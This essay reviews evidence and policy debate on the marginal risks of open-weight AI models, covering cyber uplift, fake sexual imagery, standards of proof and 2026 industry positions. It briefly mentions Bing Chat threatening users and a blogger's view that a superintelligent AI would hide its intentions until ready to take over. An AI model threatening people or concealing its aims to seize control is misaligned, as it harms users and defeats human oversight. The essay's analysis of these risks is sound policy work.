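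Null results go out of date quickly under these conditions. In an earlier RAND uplift study, AI gave people no statistically significant advantage at hacking. For RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. AISI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so an open-weight model could probably do much the same by June.

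The evidence on investment is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that at the start of November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of security holes in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, which is roughly what Kapoor and colleagues had predicted. Three weeks later, the NCSC published its statement about AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true, since attackers may take up AI without breaking into more systems overall. Still, the NCSC statement gave readers reason to reconsider any reassurance they had taken from the first report.

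The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This supports the authors' view that ordinary defences work against AI-assisted attacks, but it doesn't show that the added risk is low. Their assumption was about what defenders would actually do, and many organisations had left known holes open for years. A familiar attack can also add risk if it becomes much cheaper, because criminals can then try it on many more victims.

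The assumption about the balance between attack and defence looks weakest. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the three officials behind the November statement, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence isn't mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. By December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which concerns the most advanced models generally and not open weights in particular. Defenders have one advantage for now, because the automated tools make a lot of noise and are easy to spot. The NCSC doesn't expect this to last if someone designs them for stealth.

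So the February 2024 judgment that the risk was "low" is not a reliable guide to the risk at the end of 2026. It may well have been right when Kapoor and colleagues made it, since the models available then were far weaker and nothing in the later record shows attackers succeeding with them at that time.

### Why the evidence on sexual imagery came first

For NCII, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from the start. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image models let people train a version on one particular person, which others could then use without any skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone. Developers of closed image models can block such requests, but users of open ones can easily get around the restrictions.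 Open models therefore add risk compared with both older tools and closed models, which no one has yet been able to show for hacking.

The record on child sexual abuse material also points to added risk, as the 2023 study had already found. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that by March 2026, modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic material of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that the volume might overwhelm the police. Interconnects argues against limits on open language models but accepts that image models are "well past the first red line" because they enable fake sexual images of real people.

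Evidence appeared here first partly because the harmful product is an image that circulates. Victims or people who know them may recognise a face and report it, and researchers can count images on the forums where offenders share them. People also post the customised models publicly, which helps connect the images to the software. A phishing email carries no comparable sign of how its sender wrote it. In the hacking cases, investigators learned which models the attackers used by examining the attackers' systems.

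Image misuse also started earlier. In 2022 and 2023, image models could already produce harmful images on their own, while language models could do only a small part of the work of a computer break-in. The early evidence on images reflects that earlier start as well as the greater visibility of image misuse, and it doesn't show that every other kind of misuse was less dangerous.

Researchers could examine what offenders were sharing, so they would have had a fair chance of finding out if open image models had added little. Their counts still miss images that never leave the maker's device and victims who never learn that the images exist. The lack of evidence about spear-phishing is a weaker test, because a fraudster could have used an open-weight model every day since 2023 without recipients being able to tell.

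## How much evidence policy should require

People who agree about how likely the marginal risk is to be high can still disagree about what governments should do before anyone knows. Kapoor and colleagues want research before any further intervention. Under that policy, developers could keep publishing weights in the meantime, and anyone who wanted to stop them would bear the burden of proof.

### Two calls for more evidence in 2024

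NTIA took a similar position in July 2024. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, the agency concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions on open weights "are warranted" or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". The report's chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting release, monitoring the field while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring, advising against restrictions "at this time" but wanting the government to remain able to restrict certain classes of model later.

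NTIA's conclusion is even-handed about the evidence, but its recommendation still favors release by default. The word "definitively" also sets a very high standard of proof. Governments seldom have definitive evidence when they regulate, and an unproven danger may still justify a precaution that imposes little burden. NTIA partly allowed for this by accepting that the government could compel audits and disclosures where appropriate.

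NTIA held back partly because, as *Policy Approaches* warned, the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. NTIA also acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence that would justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Governments get some warning if a closed model shows a capability first, and NTIA recommended measuring how long open models take to catch up. AISI estimates that they take four to seven months for hacking abilities, which leaves little time to pass a law.

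On 24 September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other academics proposed a more general standard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Several of them, including Bommasani, Liang and Narayanan, had also worked on the longer open-model paper. The proposal came during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. They expected much more powerful and riskier models in the near future, and they asked for laboratory testing, reports of real harm and a "blueprint" matching conditions, such as a specific capability, to policy responses.

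Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that this blueprint resembled the "if-then commitments" that most large AI companies had already promised to develop. Under these commitments, a developer adopts a specified protection once a model reaches a specified capability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer might have to secure the weights against theft by terrorists. The newsletter argued that anyone serious about evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers in advance, because legislation begun after a model had crossed one might take another two years.

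### The case that the evidence is biased

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the fullest reply to the September statement and to similar calls from politicians, investors and researchers. It does not discuss the two papers on open-weight models, but its argument is relevant to them because one of the calls it quotes is about marginal risk. In that call, the investor Martin Casado asks governments to wait until they understand AI's marginal risks.

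Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is biased, so a policy of waiting for evidence will systematically neglect some problems. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a model openly insults a group, but have more trouble detecting the subtler associations that remain after training has stopped the insults. And some disasters have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was lost in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

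The shuttle example supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Nine flights without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight, so the flight record was not strong evidence of safety. The warnings were also evidence, and a government that gave engineering analysis its proper weight could have demanded a high standard of evidence and still stopped the launch. The point about disclosure applies more directly to open weights, because developers decide which tests to run and publish, and most of the model families that RAND reviewed met none of its recommended practices.

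Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning the release of weights. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring documentation, testing and reporting. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, because those rules produce the missing information.

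They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They argue that without such duties, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since an engineer's email about a fault can be used against the company in a lawsuit. In response to the fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that heavier rules were needed.

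That is a good answer as long as the duties stay light. Some of the 15 measures would also be less useful for open-weight models. A developer who can't see who is running a model can report little about its use, and a shutdown procedure covers only systems the developer still controls. Most of the new evidence would have to come from tests before release and from incident reports by people other than the developer.

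Casper and colleagues also criticized the September statement for not disclosing conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen authors (Li, Pineau, Varoquaux, Stoica and Liang) had ties to companies that regulation might affect, among them Meta, Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not say which. Their next article, published in Science in July 2025, disclosed more, including Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's at Together AI. It also listed ties that Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, such as Arora's part-time job at Meta. Leaving these out of a political statement was a real fault. The omission gave readers a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it did not refute the argument, and developers of closed models also have interests in how governments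 treat open ones.

### What the 2025 reply conceded

All seventeen signatories of the September statement wrote the Science article with three co-authors, and they cite Casper and colleagues. They concede that evidence-based policy has at times been "co-opted to justify inaction", and give the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Most of this is process regulation, so by mid-2025 the two sides largely agreed on what to do first.

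The group kept marginal risk as its measure, but defined it only against existing technology such as search engines and not against closed models. The authors did not accept ignorance as a reason for substantive limits, though Casper and colleagues had not claimed that it was one. They dropped the phrase "high evidentiary standard" but did not explicitly reject it. They mentioned if-then plans only as a subject for future work, so they did not provide the concrete triggers that Transformer had requested.

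The definition of evidence had also broadened. Six weeks earlier, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, prepared at Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had counted predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. They also judged that the evidence of AI's contribution to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks had grown since their March 2025 draft. Under this definition, policymakers can require strong evidence without waiting for people to be harmed, but they have to rely on the quality of the predictions.

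### A worked example

A simple rule shows why a ban and a reporting duty can require different amounts of evidence. A policy is worth adopting when:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that the marginal risk is high, r is the share of the harm that the policy would prevent, L is the size of the harm if the risk is high, and C is the policy's cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that L is 1,000. A ban on releasing weights prevents half the harm (r = 0.5) and costs 50, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 50 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.10. A reporting duty prevents a twentieth of the harm (r = 0.05) and costs 1, so it is worthwhile if p is above 1 / (0.05 × 1,000) = 0.02.

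In the earlier Bayesian example, a null result lowered a 30% probability to about 27% if it came from weak studies and to about 4% if it came from strong studies.

| Probability of high risk | Ban (cost 50) | Reporting duty (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27, after weak studies | Averts 135: worthwhile | Averts 13.5: worthwhile |
| 0.04, after strong studies | Averts 20: not worthwhile | Averts 2: worthwhile |

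A null result can therefore defeat the case for a ban, but here only if the studies had a good chance of detecting the risk. An optimist whose initial estimate was 5% would still estimate about 4% after the weak studies and would reject the ban, while the person at 27% would support it. Both should accept the reporting duty, as Casper and colleagues' distinction implies.

The result for the ban depends heavily on r, the share of harm averted. If attackers could get an equally capable model from a country without a ban, r might fall to 0.1. The probability of high risk would then have to exceed 0.50 to justify the ban.

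### Irreversibility and lost benefits

Governments can also wait for more evidence, but whether it arrives before or after release matters more for open weights than for most products, because governments can lift a ban later but nobody can recall published weights. A study that finds a high risk after release may help with the next model, but it comes too late to keep the released one from attackers.

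Suppose a government delays a release while researchers run a study with a 0.9 chance of detecting a high risk and a 0.05 chance of a false alarm. The delay itself reduces the net benefit by 5, and the government bans the release only if the study finds a high risk. For someone who puts the probability of a high risk at 0.04, an immediate ban has an expected loss of 30, while testing first has an expected gain of about 9. For someone who puts it at 0.27, the expected gains are 85 from an immediate ban and about 103 from testing first. Both do better by testing first. But if the study had only a 0.2 chance of detecting a high risk, the first person would expect to lose about 4 by waiting for it. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for a pause if researchers have a good test to run, but a much weaker one otherwise.

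The benefits lost under a ban count against it. NTIA credits open weights with bringing more people into AI research and loosening the largest developers' control of the market. If a ban's total cost were 150 instead of 50, p would have to exceed 0.30 to justify it, and even the person who estimates p at 0.27 would reject it. Some of these losses are also irreversible, because allowing the model later wouldn't recover the research that people would have done in the meantime.

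### Can anyone estimate the probability?

This arithmetic assumes a defensible number for p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can defend such a number for the most extreme risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, using a reliable theory or relying on personal judgment. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events, and no theory of it compares with the physics of asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. Those records can't show which group is right. Someone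 who never gave any event less than a 1% chance would badly overstate rare dangers, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to expose the error.

They also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable citizens could reject, and they cite limits on open releases as a policy that would harm some people more than others. In a footnote, they call the burden of evidence asymmetric because it falls on those who want the restrictions. The decision rule illustrates their concern. If L were a million instead of a thousand, the rule would justify a ban whenever p exceeded 1 in 10,000, and no forecaster can reliably distinguish a probability that small from zero.

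This argument is much weaker against restrictions aimed at ordinary misuse. There are past cases of fraud, hacking and fake sexual imagery to study, and experiments can measure how much a model helps a novice, so there is evidence for estimating p. A reader also objected in a comment on the essay that the uncertainty applies equally to Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and a cheap reporting duty comes close to meeting that standard.

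Their later work puts more weight on what restrictions can achieve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy and resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. They returned to open weights in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the institute. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for limits based on anticipated harm than for those based on demonstrated harm. They want an even stronger justification when a limit burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking.

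In the example, Kapoor and Narayanan's main claim is that r is small. They argue that because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, trying to contain dangerous capabilities can delay their spread by a few months at most. Governments that wanted a longer delay would need licensing and restrictions on open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fund security testing in hospitals and schools and better screening of synthetic biology orders, which help no matter who built the model. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, which makes it risky to rely on resilience alone.

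### The positions in 2026

In July 2026 the dispute reached the largest AI companies. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

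On 24 July, Microsoft published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They included OpenAI, as well as Meta, Databricks, Together AI and Probabl, four of the companies that Casper and colleagues had named in their conflict-of-interest charge. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard would require stronger evidence from regulators than the California report, which counts predictions as evidence. It is also poorly suited to irreversible harm, because somebody has to suffer the harm before it counts as demonstrated.

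Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a company statement a few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones but wants testing to establish whether they are. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because he fears that in biology attackers could move quickly while a defence took years.

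Mandatory testing is process regulation, but a rule against releasing models that fail would be substantive regulation. If developers had no way to make powerful open-weight models pass, that rule would amount to a ban on them. Amodei's statement does not specify what should happen after a failure, though it mentions research that might make open weights safer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes a tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. That would put much of the burden of proof on the developer.

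In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that campaigners should spend their political capital on early action only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He is content to wait on open weights because he expects hacking and biological attacks to give warning. He argues that governments would react to a damaging wave of hacking long before society collapsed, and that AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He admits that biological attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that none might happen in between. A ban imposed after the first attack would also leave people with the weights they had already downloaded, so his plan is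 safe only if the models released by then are still too weak to make the next attack much worse.
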